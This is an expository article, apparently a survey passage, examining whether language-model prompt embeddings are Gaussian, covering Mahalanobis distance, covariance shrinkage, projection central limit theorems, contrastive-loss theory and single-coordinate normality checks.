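# Do language-model embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution? The shape of real prompt embeddings

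## Prompt embeddings and the Gaussian model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. To do this, it turns the text into vectors, which are lists of a few thousand numbers that carry a lot of information about the text's meaning. Researchers also use these vectors for tasks such as scoring how unusual a prompt is or filtering out harmful requests. These methods often need a description of where the vectors for ordinary prompts lie, and a common choice is the multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Whether real prompt vectors follow a Gaussian depends on which vectors are tested and what counts as following it.

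### From prompt to vector

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks each token up in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A stack of layers then works on those rows. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

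$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward term transforms the vector at a single position. The state after any layer is the initial embedding plus all the updates so far, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

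A hidden state is the vector at one token and one layer. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries. A fifty-token prompt produces fifty hidden states at every layer, and most methods use only one, usually the last. Because of how attention works in these models, each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to and including its position (*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) states this formally), so only the last one depends on the whole prompt. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) describes the last prompt token as the conventional place to read the hidden state. For chat models, that study first wraps the prompt in the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is. The last token is then typically part of the template, and identical for every prompt, rather than the user's final word.

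Prompt embeddings can also be computed in other ways. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, averages the token vectors at the second-to-last layer. *LPDS* (2026), a study of how robustly models reason, includes a measure that averages the rows of the embedding matrix before any layer has run. A sentence encoder, a network trained to give texts of similar meaning nearby vectors, produces a single sentence embedding for the whole text. The term "prompt embedding" covers both the hidden state and the sentence embedding, though their distributions need not have the same shape.

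A fixed model maps each prompt to a single vector, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt. "The distribution of prompt embeddings" therefore means little unless we specify the population of prompts, the layer, and the way of combining tokens. For example, a sample that mixes programming questions with recipe requests may form two clumps, even if each kind of prompt would form one on its own.

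The results of fitting a Gaussian to embeddings depend heavily on the layer. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted one Gaussian per layer to the token vectors of three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the lower layers, common tokens sat near the centre of the Gaussian and rare tokens at its edge, a pattern that faded in higher layers. The layer that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences was the ninth in BERT, the eleventh in RoBERTa and the sixth in XLNet.

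The choice of token also matters, at least for classification. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) detected harmful prompts from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale to 100, was 86.3 with the last token and 84.1 with the average over tokens. The first token scored 80.6, which is odd. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's state contains nothing about the rest of the prompt and should be close to useless, and their numbers therefore deserve some caution.

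### The density, and the distance inside it

A Gaussian in d dimensions has two parameters. The mean μ is the centre. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, a measure of how each pair of coordinates moves together. The density is

$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{-1/2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right)$$

The vector x enters only through the quadratic expression in the exponent. The square root of that expression is the Mahalanobis distance D, the distance from the mean in units of the data's own spread. Being 3 units out along a direction where prompts vary by 10 counts for little, while 3 units along a direction where they vary by 0.1 counts for a lot. Taking logarithms gives −log p(x) = ½D² plus a constant, so ranking prompts by how improbable they are under the Gaussian is the same as ranking them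 by D. Li and colleagues used exactly this to turn a fitted Gaussian into a score for surprise. (Usage varies: *LPDS* gives the name "Mahalanobis distance" to D² itself.)

Whitening makes the geometry easier to see by subtracting the mean and multiplying by the inverse square root of the covariance: z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). The new vector has mean zero and identity covariance, and its length, the radius, equals D. The operation is reversible, and *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that whitening the residual stream leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged once one refits the unembedding matrix.

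If x is Gaussian, the entries of z are d independent standard normal variables. D², the sum of their squares, then follows the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d. The radius follows the corresponding chi distribution.

For d = 4096, the squared distance from the mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The distance itself is about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so nearly every draw falls between 62 and 66. Draws land this far from the mean, even though the density is highest there, because the volume of a thin shell grows as the 4,095th power of its radius. This growth outweighs the falling density until the radius reaches about 64. The chance of a draw landing within 32 of the mean is below 10⁻⁵⁶⁵. Under this model, an ordinary prompt sits about 64 units from the average of all prompts, and a prompt close to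 that average would be extremely rare.

Whitened coordinates have variance 1 whatever their distribution, so the mean of D² is d for any distribution with covariance Σ. A root-mean-square radius of 64 is therefore no evidence for a Gaussian. The Gaussian model also predicts a narrow spread around that radius, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and a sample with a standard deviation of 6 would refute it. But a narrow spread is only weak evidence for a Gaussian, because independent coordinates with almost any well-behaved distribution also give a thin shell.

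### Three claims that go by one name

"The embeddings are Gaussian" can mean that each coordinate distribution, the distribution of one vector entry over many prompts, is normal. The pooled distribution instead combines all entries of all vectors, and it can be non-normal even when every coordinate is normal. For example, if all coordinates are normal with the same mean, but half have standard deviation 1 and half have standard deviation 3, the pooled histogram has visibly heavier tails than a normal distribution and an excess kurtosis of 1.9. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and positive for heavier tails.

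A much stronger claim is that the whole vector is jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of its coordinates is normal. Normal coordinates do not guarantee this. Let X be standard normal, toss a fair coin, and set Y = X on heads and Y = −X on tails. Y is also standard normal by symmetry, and it is uncorrelated with X because XY is equally likely to be X² or −X². The covariance matrix is the identity, so whitening changes nothing, and testing each coordinate for normality would not reveal the problem. But all the points lie on two crossing lines, and X + Y equals zero with probability 1/2, which is impossible for a normal variable with positive variance. A jointly Gaussian pair with this covariance would also be independent, but here Y always has the same absolute value as X.

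Real word vectors can depart from the Gaussian model. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, modelled fastText and BERT vectors with Gaussians to find which coordinates encode grammatical properties. After a reviewer raised the issue, they conceded that the embeddings are "unlikely to be Gaussian", and they plotted two fastText coordinates for Portuguese number that do not look jointly Gaussian. Their Gaussian model had not favoured that pair. They found it by fitting a heavier-tailed model, which suggests that a search using a Gaussian model can miss departures from it. These vectors represent words, not prompts, so the example shows one way the Gaussian model can fail but gives little evidence of how common such failures are.

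The third claim is that a Gaussian is good enough for a given use. This can be true even if the joint claim is false. Li and colleagues knew of the Portuguese example but kept the Gaussian because nobody had shown which distribution would fit better. Their most accurate Gaussian model, fitted to RoBERTa embeddings, picked the acceptable sentence in 83.0% of BLiMP's 67,000 minimal pairs. Neither Gaussian mixtures nor one-class support vector machines improved on it significantly.

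How closely embeddings must follow a Gaussian depends on how a method uses the fitted distribution. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance to rank inputs by familiarity, with low distances for inputs like the training set and high distances for others. This ranking can still be useful when the Gaussian fits fairly poorly. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) also needed a cut-off, which they set from the observed scores of 200 clean examples rather than from a chi-square table. A jailbreak detector of this type can work even when the vectors are far from Gaussian. Estimating how often a model gives a very rare output requires a Gaussian that fits well in the tail, because the estimate takes a probability directly from there.

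Two kinds of departure from the Gaussian model come up often. A scale mixture is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random factor that differs from input to input. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of several Gaussian densities, each with its own centre and covariance, as one would expect if prompts fall into topics. *Trust The Typical* (2026) fits a Gaussian mixture to statistics of safe prompts and chooses the number of components with a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. Any detector that fits one Gaussian to safe prompts and a different one to unsafe prompts also models the traffic as a whole as a mixture, which is not itself Gaussian.

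In the scale mixture, each coordinate can look almost Gaussian even when the vector as a whole is far from Gaussian. If the random size has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of about 0.12, which would be hard to see in a histogram. But the random size scales all the coordinates together, so in 4,096 dimensions the radius has a standard deviation of about 6.4, compared with 0.7 for a Gaussian.

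"Heavy-tailed" also has two senses. Loosely, it means that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, as in this example. Strictly, it means that the tails follow a power law, so the chance of exceeding t shrinks in proportion to t raised to a fixed negative power. This is far slower than the normal curve's exponential decline.

### Why the model is convenient

The mean and covariance determine a Gaussian completely, and most quantities of interest have a formula. For any fixed direction v, the projection v·x is also normal, with mean v·μ and variance vᵀΣv. If the vector is split into two blocks and the second is observed to equal a, the first is still Gaussian, with mean μ₁ + Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹(a − μ₂) and covariance Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹Σ₂₁. The mean depends on a, but the covariance does not, so observing the second block narrows the first by the same amount whatever its value. The coin-toss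 pair does not have this property, since a large X leaves Y with a large spread.

These formulas save computation. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues would have had to train about 38,400 neural networks for each grammatical property to find the 50 most informative of BERT's 768 coordinates by the usual greedy search. With a Gaussian, they fitted the full vector once and obtained the model for any subset by deleting the rows and columns for the other coordinates.

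Both Torroba Hennigen and colleagues and Li and colleagues justify choosing the Gaussian by maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is, and the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all densities with a given mean and covariance. To prove this, let p be the Gaussian and q any other density with the same mean and covariance. Since log p is a quadratic function of x, its average is the same under q as under p, and equals minus the entropy of p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p therefore equals the entropy of p minus the entropy of q. This divergence is never negative, so the entropy of q cannot exceed that of p.

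So the Gaussian assumes the least beyond the mean and covariance, and Li and colleagues call it "a reasonable default". That is fair when only those two moments are known. But a researcher with ten thousand prompt vectors can check the fourth moment directly. Maximum entropy is therefore a reason to start with a Gaussian, but it isn't evidence that the vectors follow one.

### The price of the covariance matrix

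At d = 4096, the covariance matrix has 4096 × 4097 / 2 distinct entries, about 8.4 million. A sample of n prompts varies in at most n − 1 directions, so with 4,096 prompts or fewer, the sample covariance has no inverse and the Gaussian density can't be computed. *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation* (2026) had this problem with 100 samples of brain scan data in 200 dimensions, where the determinant of the sample covariance was zero and no likelihood could be reported.

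More data makes the estimated covariance matrix invertible long before it makes the inverse accurate. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, pointed out that inverting the usual estimate can amplify its errors. The matrix's eigenvalues are the variances along its principal directions, and in a sample the largest come out too large and the smallest too small. Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so a direction with an underestimated variance makes new points look too far away. If we estimate the covariance of perfectly Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions from 8,192 of them, those vectors will have a typical Mahalanobis radius of 64, as they should, but a new vector from the same source will have a radius of about 90.

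Shrinkage is the standard remedy. It replaces the sample covariance S by a weighted average of S and a multiple of the identity:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

This pulls every eigenvalue towards their common average, and Ledoit and Wolf's formula computes the weight α from the data. With α = 0.5, each eigenvalue moves halfway to the average. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested shrinkage in their harm detector on Llama-3.1-8B, where F1 was 61.3 with the raw inverse and 86.3 with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Cruder fixes did nearly as well. Ignoring all correlations gave 85.2, and adding a small constant to the diagonal gave 86.0. With only 100 training examples, the small constant scored higher than Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, 81.7 to 79.6.

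Shrinkage does not always help much. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, say the improvement can be "gigantic or minuscule", and that it is small when the true eigenvalues are widely dispersed or the sample is large relative to the dimension. Hidden states may have widely dispersed eigenvalues, because a few coordinates can be much larger than the rest. To address this problem, Ledoit and Wolf corrected each eigenvalue by its own amount.

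Another option is to estimate fewer parameters. *TrajGuard* (2026) projects hidden states onto a few principal components before fitting Gaussians to them, and also shrinks the covariance. Min and colleagues, who had 200 examples, kept only the variance of each coordinate and later applied Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to the 28 to 48 scores from the layers.

All these repairs make it harder to test whether the vectors are Gaussian. A shrunken or diagonal covariance does not whiten the data exactly, so the radius need not follow the chi distribution even when the vectors are perfectly Gaussian. A projection to fewer dimensions tests only the dimensions that remain. A sound check therefore needs a covariance-matched clone, which is a set of artificial Gaussian vectors with the same number, mean and covariance as the real ones, put through the same procedure. If the clone's radius also deviates from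 the chi distribution, the cause is the covariance estimate, not the embeddings.

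## Mathematical reasons to expect a Gaussian, and their limits

There are mathematical reasons to expect embeddings to be roughly Gaussian, even without looking at data. The most general is a theorem about high-dimensional vectors from any source. Others are based on the loss function used to train an encoder. Most of these arguments imply something weaker than joint Gaussianity, and those based on loss functions apply more to image and sentence encoders than to the hidden states of chat models.

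### Why most projections look normal

Under mild conditions, projecting whitened prompt vectors in d dimensions onto a single direction θ gives a histogram close to a standard normal curve for most choices of θ. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) credits this result, the projection central limit theorem, to Sudakov (1978), Diaconis and Freedman (1984) and Klartag (2007).

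It holds because the projection θ·x of a fixed vector x onto a random θ is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance |x|²/d, and the projections of two nearly perpendicular vectors onto the same θ are almost independent. So if most pairs of vectors are nearly perpendicular, the projections of a large sample onto one θ behave like independent draws, and their histogram is nearly the same for most directions. If the vectors also have nearly equal lengths, that common histogram is a single normal curve.

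Whitening provides the near-perpendicularity that the theorem requires. For two independent whitened vectors in d dimensions, the squared dot product averages d, so the typical cosine between them is about 1/√d, or 1/64 when d = 4,096. Without whitening, the typical squared cosine between centred vectors is about 1/PR, where PR = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²) is the participation ratio, an effective count of the directions that carry the variance. If a single coordinate carries half the total variance, the participation ratio is at most 4, however many dimensions the vector has, and the theorem gives no reason to expect normal projections.

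The condition on lengths matters less. If the lengths vary, the histogram follows a scale mixture of normals, which is still close to normal when the variation is modest.

A distribution can be far from Gaussian even when its projections onto most directions look normal. *Shared Gaussianization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a distribution that puts equal probability on the 2d points with a single nonzero entry, equal to √d or −√d. In 4,096 dimensions, that gives 8,192 points with mean zero and identity covariance, so whitening changes nothing. The projection onto a random θ takes the values ±64θᵢ, and the numbers 64θᵢ look like draws from a standard normal, so the histogram is a bell curve. A histogram of any single coordinate would look very different, since each coordinate is zero 4,095 times out of 4,096. The theorem covers most directions but gives no guarantee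 for any particular one, including the model's own axes.

A distribution can be exactly Gaussian along every axis without being jointly Gaussian. Ahnouch and Elaachak describe a many-dimensional version of the coin-toss pair, which takes the absolute values of d mutually correlated standard normal variables and gives each an independent random sign. Each resulting coordinate is exactly standard normal and no two are correlated, but their absolute values are. With a correlation of 0.1 between the original variables in 4,096 dimensions, the radius has a standard deviation of about 4, compared with 0.7 for a standard Gaussian.

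Normal-looking projections are therefore weak evidence that the joint distribution is Gaussian, because they would appear even if it were not. Ahnouch and Elaachak slightly overstate this when they write that the theorem guarantees near-normal coordinates, which therefore provide no information about the joint distribution. The theorem has conditions, and the model's axes are not random directions, so a coordinate that clearly fails a normality test is real evidence against a Gaussian.

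### What a contrastive loss determines

A more specific argument concerns contrastive training, which developers use for many sentence encoders and for image-text models such as CLIP. Each training example is a pair of items that belong together, such as an image and its caption, or two random crops of one photograph. Training moves the vectors of a pair together and pushes them away from the other vectors in the batch. The standard loss, InfoNCE, scales every vector to unit length. For N pairs (uᵢ, vᵢ) it is

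$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

where τ is a constant called the temperature. Betser, Gofer and colleagues (2026), in *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution*, study this loss in the limit of very large batches, where it splits into two terms. The alignment term falls as the two vectors of a pair get closer. The uniformity term is lowest when the vectors spread evenly over the unit sphere.

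By the Maxwell–Poincaré theorem, the coordinates of a uniform random point on a high-dimensional sphere are approximately normal. On the unit sphere in d dimensions, one coordinate s has density proportional to (1 − s²)^((d−3)/2). Rescaling to x = √d·s gives a density proportional to (1 − x²/d)^((d−3)/2), which tends to exp(−x²/2) as d grows. Any fixed number k of rescaled coordinates also becomes jointly Gaussian, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

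The harder part is to show that the directions do spread evenly, because alignment and uniformity can conflict. Betser and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[u\cdot v]\;\le\;\eta^2+(1-\eta^2)\,|m|^2$$

where m is the mean of the unit vectors. The number η² measures how well the original item predicts a randomly altered view of it. It is 1 if the original fully determines the view and 0 if the two are independent. An encoder can push alignment above η² only by moving the mean away from zero, which makes the spread less even.

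From here Betser and colleagues take two routes. The first assumes that alignment reaches a fixed plateau during training. That leaves only the uniformity term to minimise, and its minimum is the uniform distribution, so the coordinates of the unit vectors become normal. To extend this to the encoder's raw output, they also assume a thin shell, meaning that the raw lengths concentrate around a single value as the dimension grows. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, and they present the plateau as a plausible scenario that training often resembles, which they do not claim to prove.

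The other route drops both assumptions and adds a penalty to the loss, β(λE|z|² − H), where z is the raw vector and H is the entropy of its distribution. The penalty favours short, spread-out vectors. This route assumes that uniformly distributed directions can approach the alignment ceiling η² as d grows. A lopsided distribution could still gain up to (1 − η²)|m|²/τ from better alignment, but it would raise the penalty by at least βC(d − 1)|m|², where C is a constant. A β of order 1/d is therefore enough to make the uniform distribution optimal in the limit, so the penalty can vanish as the dimension grows. If uniformly distributed directions reach the ceiling exactly, a fully Gaussian vector is an optimum.

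Only that last result describes the whole vector. The others are much weaker, covering any fixed number of coordinates. For a uniform point on a sphere of radius √d, the sum of squares of k coordinates has variance 2k(d − k)/(d + 2), whereas a Gaussian would give 2k. With ten coordinates out of 4,096, the variance is 0.3% below the Gaussian value. With 2,048 it is about half the Gaussian value, and with all 4,096 it is zero.

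Betser and colleagues do not claim that training reaches these optima, and CLIP seems to be far from them. If its caption embeddings had uniformly distributed directions and similar lengths, all 768 principal directions would have equal variance, and any 67 of them would account for 9% of the total. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that the leading 67 account for 69%.

### The lengths are free

A vector is standard Gaussian exactly when its direction is uniform, its length follows the chi distribution, and the two are independent. Ahnouch and Elaachak prove that the InfoNCE loss involves only the direction, because it depends on an encoder f only through the unit vectors f(x)/|f(x)|. Multiplying each f(x) by a positive number λ(x), which may differ from input to input, therefore leaves the cosine similarities and the loss unchanged for any batch and any temperature. In a numerical check, they rescaled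 a batch at random so that the standard deviation of the lengths went from 0.67 to 140.4, and the loss stayed at 35.766749.

So InfoNCE cannot favour one distribution of lengths over another. Ahnouch and Elaachak also show how to produce any distribution of lengths, independent of direction, without changing the loss. They give each input a rank between 0 and 1 among those that share its direction, and set its length to that quantile of the desired distribution. This construction needs a continuum of inputs that map to each direction, so it does not apply literally to prompts, but the loss does not depend on length for any inputs.

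The lengths in Betser and colleagues' theorems must therefore come from something other than InfoNCE. They come from the thin-shell assumption in the plateau argument and from the penalty in the penalised argument. Up to a constant, this penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the embeddings to a Gaussian. The divergence is the sum of a term for the directions and a term for the lengths given the direction, and the second term is zero only if the lengths follow the Gaussian's own distribution. By the same reasoning, a different reference distribution in the penalty would give different lengths. Betser and colleagues note that InfoNCE alone does not constrain the lengths, so the disagreement is mostly about whether "induces" is too strong a word for their title.

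The free-length theorem covers only the loss, so other parts of training may still control the lengths. Betser and colleagues cite work in which weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, narrowed the spread of lengths. Ahnouch and Elaachak reply that their measurements contradict the thin-shell assumption, but they rely on the lengths of whitened vectors, while the assumption concerns raw ones. In the six image encoders they tested, the raw lengths had a standard deviation of only 2% to 7% of the mean, while the whitened lengths varied too much for a Gaussian. The two measures of length agree only if the raw vectors' variance is already equal in all directions, so the evidence counts more against uniform directions than against a thin shell.

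### Making embeddings Gaussian on purpose

A Gaussian can also be a training target. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, train image encoders to give similar vectors to different views of an image, and add a loss term that pushes the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian. They argue that this is the best distribution when nobody knows what tasks the encoder will serve. If someone later fits a linear predictor to the embeddings by least squares, the total variance of the fitted coefficients is proportional to the sum of 1/λₖ, where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance. For a fixed total variance of the embeddings, this sum is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. For example, two directions with variance 1 each give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.8 and 0.2 give about 5.6.

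This part of the argument requires only equal variances, which the 8,192-point distribution also has. The case for a Gaussian shape rests on a theorem about predictors that average the labels of nearby embeddings. Their bias depends on the average squared gradient of the log density, and the isotropic Gaussian minimizes this average for a given total variance.

The term that pushes the embeddings towards this target is called SIGReg, for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation. It relies on the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are equal if all their one-dimensional projections are equal. At each training step, SIGReg draws a set of random directions (256 by default in the published code), projects the batch onto each one, and computes the Epps–Pulley statistic

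$$T = n\int\left|\hat\varphi(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt$$

Here φ̂(t) is the average of exp(itx) over the n projected values x, exp(−t²/2) is its expected value for a standard normal, and w(t) is a weight. The average of T over the directions is a smooth function of the embeddings, so gradient descent can reduce it. In one demonstration, Balestriero and LeCun took 100 Gaussian samples in 1,024 dimensions and rearranged two of the coordinates into an X shape. Each coordinate was normal and the covariance was the identity, much as in the coin-toss pair. Gradient descent with ten random directions per step removed the X.

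Zhao and colleagues confirm that in the ideal case, with exact agreement between views and every direction tested, the loss is zero only if the embeddings are exactly Gaussian, as intended. But in practice SIGReg uses a limited number of random directions and a limited batch, and by the projection central limit theorem, random directions are poorly suited to detecting departures from normality.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) quantify this in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. If Gaussian embeddings fill only r of the d dimensions but keep the same total variance, the variance of their projections differs from one random direction to the next. It averages 1, and its own variance across directions is 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). Even for isotropic vectors, the variance estimated from a batch of n scatters around 1, with a sampling variance of about 2/n. SIGReg can detect the empty dimensions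 only if the variance across directions is large compared with the sampling variance, and neither depends on how many directions SIGReg uses. If half of 4,096 dimensions are empty, the two are equal at a batch size of about 4,100.

They also used gradient descent to build low-rank batches that score well on SIGReg. With 256 vectors in 64 dimensions, every batch that spanned only 48 dimensions passed the test at the 5% level, as did 90% of those that spanned 32. Ordinary training may not produce such batches, and it can accumulate a weak signal over many steps, so measurements on trained encoders are better evidence. Das and Chaudhari trained an encoder with SIGReg on Tiny-ImageNet, a small image dataset, and measured its embeddings of 10,000 images. After 200 epochs, the participation ratio was about 40 out of 64, while isotropic vectors would score nearly 64.

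Das and Chaudhari also object to the Gaussian target itself. The optimality theorem in *LeJEPA* concerns the worst case over all tasks, and they argue that natural tasks have structure that can favour unequal variances. The alignment term conflicts with a Gaussian too. If the embeddings of all views of an image have length ρ and their directions disagree by D, that image contributes ρ²D to the alignment term. For a given set of lengths, the total is lowest when the images with the most disagreement, typically the ambiguous ones, have the shortest embeddings. Length then depends on direction, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent.

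They tested this on ImageNet-100, where SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy. Replacing it with separate penalties on the lengths, the directions and the dependence between them gave 80.0%, and removing the penalty on dependence raised this to 81.0%. Their title overstates the case, because they reject only the independence of length and direction. The version without the dependence penalty still pushes lengths toward a chi distribution and directions toward a uniform one, and on Tiny-ImageNet its embeddings were closer to isotropic than SIGReg's, with a participation ratio of 49 to 53.

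Two other papers argue similarly for a Gaussian target. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) considers data generated from independent hidden variables that change over time with additive noise. If those variables are Gaussian and training has made the embeddings Gaussian, the best-aligned encoder recovers the variables up to a rotation. Within this class of worlds, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) derives a Gaussian target from the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep only what helps to predict something else. Both papers give reasons to make embeddings Gaussian, but neither shows that a model trained without a term encouraging this has Gaussian embeddings.

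### Next-token prediction

Chat models learn mostly by predicting the next token, and the contrastive theorems do not apply to them. If h is the final vector for a prompt, w_v the row of the unembedding matrix for token v, and y the token that follows, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(w_y\cdot h)}{\sum_v \exp(w_v\cdot h)}$$

The next-token loss is similar to InfoNCE, except that its denominator sums over a fixed vocabulary instead of the other prompts in the batch. It therefore has no term that spreads prompts evenly over a sphere. Two prompts with the same distribution of next tokens can share a vector without increasing the loss.

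The argument about free lengths still partly holds. Models like Llama-3 normalise the final vector before unembedding it, so rescaling the vector just before normalisation leaves the scores unchanged, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The next-token loss therefore does not fix the lengths there either. At earlier layers the scale does matter, because later layers add their updates to the vector, and the same update changes a short vector proportionally more than a long one.

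Betser and colleagues' closest evidence about language models comes from image classifiers, whose loss has the same form, with classes in place of tokens. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, once with a contrastive loss and once with a supervised one. After contrastive training, 96% of the coordinates passed a normality test, compared with 6% after supervised training. This is a reason for caution about expecting Gaussian embeddings from language models, although ten classes are a poor stand-in for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

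The ordinary central limit theorem does not guarantee that hidden states are normal. A hidden state is the sum of the initial embedding and many updates, but the 64 updates in Llama-3-8B (two in each of 32 layers) differ in size, and each depends on the previous ones. The projection theorem is a stronger argument because it does not depend on how the model was trained. It gives some reason to expect random projections of hidden states to look normal, provided that a few coordinates do not dominate the variance.

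### Why the fit can never be exact

A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many prompts. Any fixed model maps each prompt to a single vector, so its prompt embeddings lie in a countable set, and a non-degenerate Gaussian assigns every such set probability zero. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Between the embedding distribution and the Gaussian, this distance is 1, the maximum possible.

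Discreteness also breaks the penalised argument for InfoNCE if one applies it literally to text. The penalty is infinite for any distribution on a countable set, so every encoder has an infinite loss and there is no optimum. Betser and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no single input has positive probability, which they say adding a tiny amount of noise can ensure. Adding noise is natural for pixels but less so for tokens, although one could add it to the embeddings instead.

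In practice, discreteness probably matters little for the overall shape. Betser and colleagues trained a linear encoder on sparse binary vectors, and the share of coordinates that passed a normality test rose from 30% before training to 97% after 100 epochs. The number of possible points is also very large, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10²⁵⁵ different fifty-token prompts. Repetition in real traffic is a bigger problem, because if 1% of prompts are the same greeting, 1% of the embeddings are identical.

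Normalisation layers add a geometric constraint. RMSNorm, the kind in Llama models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain gᵢ. Ignoring the tiny constant again, the output y satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{y_i}{g_i}\right)^2=d$$

so it lies on the surface of an ellipsoid. Sentence encoders that scale their output to unit length put every embedding on a sphere. Hidden states taken between layers, before any normalisation, have no such constraint.

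The limit on individual entries has no practical effect. In 4,096 dimensions an entry can be as large as 64 times its gain, and a standard normal variable exceeds 64 with probability below 10⁻⁸⁹⁰. The constraint on the whole vector matters more for methods that use the radius. If vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere, any small set of coordinates is approximately normal, but every vector has the same Mahalanobis distance, so a score based on that distance would carry no information. If the directions are not uniform, whitening distorts the surface and the radius varies again. It can vary more than it would under a Gaussian, as Ahnouch and Elaachak found for DINOv2, an image encoder that ends in a normalisation layer.

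For a fixed number of coordinates, the Maxwell–Poincaré theorem gives a Gaussian approximation with an error of order 1/d, or about 0.0002 when d = 4096. This error is negligible for an event with a probability of 10%, but it could be hundreds of times larger than the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

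## Normality checks on single coordinates

Much of the published evidence for Gaussian embeddings comes from checking one coordinate at a time. A researcher embeds many texts, takes the values of a single coordinate, and compares them with a normal curve. Theory gives reason to expect a rough match in most directions, so finding one adds little evidence. The size of any departures matters more, as does whether the check could have detected them.

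### Histograms, quantile plots and moments

A histogram shows the middle of a distribution well but the tails badly. In a sample of 5,000 from a normal distribution, only about 14 values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the bars there would be almost invisible even if they were twice as tall.

A quantile plot shows more of the tails. It pairs the i-th smallest of n values with the point that has a fraction (i − ½)/n of a standard normal distribution below it. Normal data fall on a straight line, and heavy tails bend the line down at the left end and up at the right. Researchers sometimes reduce the plot to R², the squared correlation between the paired values. But both sets of values are in increasing order, so R² is high for almost any distribution. In large samples, a uniform distribution, which has no tails, has an R² of 0.955. A logistic distribution has an R²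 of 0.992, even though values beyond four standard deviations are 22 times as common as under a normal distribution.

Skewness and excess kurtosis are measures of a distribution's shape, and both are 0 for a normal distribution. Skewness measures lopsidedness and is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. In a sample of n independent normal values, the standard error is about √(6/n) for skewness and √(24/n) for excess kurtosis.

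Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, used all three tools on BERT. They took 224,970 token vectors from 4,000 sentences, apparently at the last layer, and examined each coordinate separately rather than pooling them. Quantile plots for the first coordinate and ten others chosen at random were nearly straight. Across all 768 coordinates, the skewness averaged 0.006 and the excess kurtosis averaged 0.96. They concluded that the third moment matches a normal distribution well and that the fourth is "a bit off".

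These averages don't show most of the departure from normality. Skewness had a standard deviation of 0.59 across coordinates, so many coordinates are clearly skewed, and the average is near zero only because left and right skews cancel. Sampling error can't explain this spread, since the standard error would be about 0.04 even if only the 4,000 sentences counted as independent observations. Excess kurtosis had a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 3.4 across coordinates. Because it can't fall below −2, such a large spread means that a minority of coordinates have far heavier tails than the rest. Eleven quantile plots could easily include none of these coordinates. If 5% of the coordinates were badly non-normal, a random eleven would include none of them 57% of the time.

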